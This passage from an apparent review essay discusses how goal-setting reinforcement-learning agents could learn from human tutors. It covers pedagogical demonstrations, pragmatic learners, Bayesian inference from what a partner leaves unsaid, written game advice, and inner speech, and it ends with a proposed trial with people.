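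GANGSTR pursues a suggested goal immediately, instead of anything else it might have done. Sigaud and colleagues think a more realistic agent should weigh the tutor's goals against its own. How it weighed them would make it more or less teachable, which they compare to personality differences between children. They add that the agent would have to communicate more with the tutor, presumably so that the tutor could tell a refusal from a misunderstanding.

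A rule for a related choice already exists. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes a family of agents that choose between practising alone and asking a tutor for help. For a strategy σ and a task ω, the agent's motivation is

motivation(σ, ω) = κ(σ) × progress(σ, ω)

Progress is the agent's recent improvement at the task when using that strategy. The factor κ accounts for how demanding the strategy is. It multiplies progress, so it has to be smaller for more demanding strategies. Suppose that practising alone has recently raised the agent's success rate by 2 percentage points and help from a tutor has raised it by 6. If κ is 1 for practice and 0.25 for the tutor, the values are 2 for practice and 1.5 for the tutor, so the agent practises alone. In earlier studies, κ was an arbitrary constant, but it could reflect how available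 and willing the tutor is.

This rule doesn't determine how the agent should treat a new goal that a tutor suggests unasked, because the agent has no record of progress on it. The agent would have to try the goal a few times before it could estimate its progress. With a learned reward function, it could also mistake false positives for progress.

### Demonstrations designed to teach

Suppose a green and a red block are close together and a blue one is further away. A teacher wants to demonstrate the goal of having the blue and green blocks close together. If the teacher pushes the blue block over to the others, the learner can't tell whether the goal was to bring it close to the green block or the red one. Moving the green block to the blue one avoids this ambiguity.

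Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained artificial teachers to make such choices. Their learner infers the goal g of a demonstration by Bayes' rule:

P(g | demonstration) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ, g)

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that the learner's policy would take action a in state s when pursuing g. In effect, the learner looks for the goal that would have made it most likely to act the same way. The "pedagogical" teacher applies the same calculation to its behaviour during training, and gets an extra reward whenever it identifies its own goal correctly. In 500 situations where two goals were easy to confuse, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a "naive" teacher trained only to reach the goals.

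The learner can train this way too, by rewarding itself when it can identify its own goal from what it did. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call such a learner "pragmatic" and one without this training "literal". They tested every combination on 35 arrangements of three blocks. The table shows how often the learner identified the goal of a demonstration and how often it could reach the goals itself.

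| Teacher and learner | Identified, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 per goal | Identified, 1,000 per goal | Reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, training the learner helped more than training the teacher. This is encouraging because engineers can change the learner but have much less control over how people teach. But teaching all 35 goals this way takes 3,500 demonstrations, or about 58 hours at one minute each, and no combination of teacher and learner mastered all the goals with fewer. The teacher also told the learner each time whether it had identified the goal correctly.

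The "pragmatic" learner learns to act in ways that make its own goals easier to recognise, which then helps it recognise the teacher's. It doesn't reason about why the teacher chose a demonstration, so calling it pragmatic is generous. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other. They also say the calculation would be hard to apply to an infinite set of goals, such as the sentences an agent might compose, because it has to compare every possible goal.

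Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani also tried the idea with instructions in a much smaller experiment, described in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. Each of the three goals was to bring two of the blocks together, and the teacher could mention only one feature of each block. "Put the blue block next to the red one" fits two of the goals, while "put the striped block next to the red one" fits only one.

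The learner guesses the goal and restates it in different words, and the teacher indicates whether the learner has understood. This exchange is a simple form of the communication that the three agents on the checklist lack. After each misunderstanding, the pragmatic learner becomes less likely to use that wording for that goal. This learner gradually adapted to teachers who preferred to mention colour or texture. The literal learner, which never changes its wording, kept making mistakes at the same rate.

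### Learning from what the partner leaves out

These teachers gave demonstrations and instructions, but similar reasoning applies to descriptions. Let p be the agent's estimate, before the partner comments, that it has achieved a certain goal. Let c be the probability that the partner would mention the goal if the agent had achieved it. If the partner doesn't mention it, Bayes' rule gives

P(achieved | not mentioned) = p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc)

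Suppose the partner nearly always comments when an animal grows (c = 0.95) but seldom calls a lamp furniture (c = 0.1). If the agent starts with a 50% probability that each goal was achieved, silence about "grow red cat" lowers it to about 5%, while silence about "grasp any furniture" lowers it only to about 47%. Closed-world labelling is the special case where c is 1.

This formula is equivalent to the weight that Elkan and Noto give to unlabelled examples when omissions are random. A pragmatic learner would instead estimate how likely an omission is by considering what else the partner could have said. *How to talk so AI will learn* illustrates this reasoning with the sentence "I ate some of the cookies". Listeners infer that some cookies are left, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

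The same reasoning could help an agent tell touching a lamp from grasping it. Suppose a mere touch and a grasp are equally likely, and "you touched the lamp" is true of both, while "you grasped the lamp" is true only of a grasp. A literal listener who hears "touched" would put the probability of a grasp at 50%. Suppose also that the partner chooses among true sentences in proportion to the probability each would lead a literal listener to assign to the actual outcome. After a grasp, "touched" has a weight of ½ and "grasped" a weight of 1, so the partner says "touched" a third of the time. After a mere touch, the partner can only say "touched". An agent that hears "touched" can therefore infer a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + ⅓), or 75%, that it did not grasp the lamp. This gives it a fairly reliable example of a near miss without the partner having to add "but you didn't grasp it".

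This works only if the agent is right about how the partner chooses what to mention. *How to talk so AI will learn* tested the effect of wrong assumptions using advice from 99 people about choosing mushrooms. Some of the advice was for a single choice, and some had to help with later choices too. A listener that took the advice literally earned 0.79 points per later choice on average. Listeners that made a fixed assumption about how far ahead the adviser was thinking earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred this from the advice earned 0.94. Even the wrong assumptions beat literal listening here, but the advisers were all trying to help and chose their sentences from a short list.

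People may stay silent for many other reasons. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Researchers could change what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that gradually withdrawing praise as the agent adopts a behaviour is a good way to teach because it saves effort. A partner who did the same with descriptions would stop mentioning red lamps once the agent could grasp them reliably, and with closed-world labelling the agent could then lose that skill.

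Inferring too much from omissions can also discourage exploration. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes a study by Bonawitz and colleagues in which children who were shown one function of a toy concentrated on it, while children who saw no demonstration were more likely to find the toy's other functions. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers played with a toy that had four functions, and instruction narrowed their exploration only if the adult had first demonstrated the target function. An agent that inferred too much from its partner's comments might never try anything the partner hadn't mentioned, which would defeat the purpose of imagining goals.

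### Advice from people who have played the game

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that does reason about why a person wrote something. It plays simple video games in which it has to discover the rules, such as which coloured squares are deadly. It maintains 20 candidate theories of the rules and judges each theory T by its own experience E and a piece of written advice L:

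P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

A language model provides P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed the theory would have written that message. Someone who believes that yellow squares kill is more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost!" than someone who doesn't. In principle, a message that mentions only yellow is also slight evidence against the theory that green squares kill too, because a player who believed that would probably have mentioned green.

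Across ten games, advice from people who had just played reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for other people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. Warnings reduced deaths by 37% to 67% in four of the games. But 11% of the messages contained errors. One message wrongly warned that green squares were dangerous, and the person and the agent who received it avoided them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times. In another game, people often left out important rules they had discovered, and the agent learned little from their advice.

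The agent learned more from advice written by a language model than from people's advice. People wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which other people understood but the agent had trouble interpreting.

Colas and colleagues did not compare their agent with ones that learn language from experience, as IMAGINE does. They explain that those agents need thousands of episodes paired with sentences and can't use a new message that they see only once. This seriously limits any agent that ordinary people are supposed to teach. The agent in *Language and Experience*, however, never has to judge whether it has achieved a goal of its own, because the games have fixed objectives. The people who gave advice also never watched it play.

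An autotelic agent could similarly use a language model to interpret comments on its behaviour. For each outcome the agent considered possible, the model would estimate how likely a person would be to make that comment. These estimates would replace a fixed c for each goal and could reflect that people seldom mention the obvious.

### Turning the partner's commentary into inner speech

With a learned reward function, an agent can judge whether it has succeeded without asking its partner. Colas and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an agent should learn to produce the rest of the partner's commentary. They follow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that adults first comment on what a child is doing, then the child talks aloud to themselves in the same way, and finally the child does so silently.

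They found four kinds of comment that existing agents could generate: descriptions of behaviour, plans, explanations and new goals. They want to extend this to everything a partner might say, including corrections and advice. The agent could directly use the sentences it generates, for instance by following its own plan. It could also learn to generate sentences purely as an exercise, because learning to describe a scene can improve how the agent represents it.

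Colas and colleagues warn that an agent may also absorb its culture's mistakes, much as support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the alternative. They propose letting the agent run experiments to test what it has been told. This would work for claims about the world, but not for the meanings of words. An agent can discover by experiment that lamps don't grow, but not that people call them furniture. If its partner rarely used the word, the agent would rarely use it in its inner commentary either.

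Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) presented a partial implementation in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*. They had a vision-language model describe recordings of human behaviour, then trained a network to generate a compressed form of these descriptions, called inner speech, from the agent's recent actions and observations. The agent generates new inner speech at regular intervals to guide a policy that imitates people. A designer can also steer the agent by describing the desired behaviour.

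On simulated robot tasks, this agent's behaviour was more varied and more like the human demonstrations than that of other imitation methods, and often more successful. It also scored higher in the cooking game *Overcooked* when paired with a model of a human player. However, it learns from demonstrations and doesn't set its own goals, and its inner speech influences its next actions but isn't used to judge whether it has succeeded. *Position* (2026) proposes, without a trial, that agents internalize whole conversations, including negotiation and criticism.

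### What a trial with people would have to test

In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 people taught a robot by demonstration while it guided their teaching. They then taught it a similar task without guidance, to test whether they had become better teachers. But the tasks were set in advance, and the people gave demonstrations instead of descriptions.

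In these trials, people never commented on the behaviour of an agent that was pursuing its own goals. Guided play with an ordinary person, the central part of Sigaud and colleagues' proposal, therefore remains untested. Rules for choosing between the agent's goals and a person's also remain untested, as does inference from what a person leaves out of a description.

IMAGINE would be a convenient place to start, because Playground's simulator records what the agent really achieved. People could watch recorded episodes and comment freely, and a program could match their comments to the 192 sentences that the scripted partner uses. Researchers could then train three reward functions on the same comments. The first would use closed-world labelling, the second would assume a fixed rate of omissions for each goal, and the third would use a language model to estimate whether the person commenting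 would have mentioned the goal if the agent had achieved it. The researchers could count each function's false positives and false negatives by comparing its output with the simulator's record. A second round, with people watching the agent live, would show whether they stop mentioning skills that the agent has mastered.
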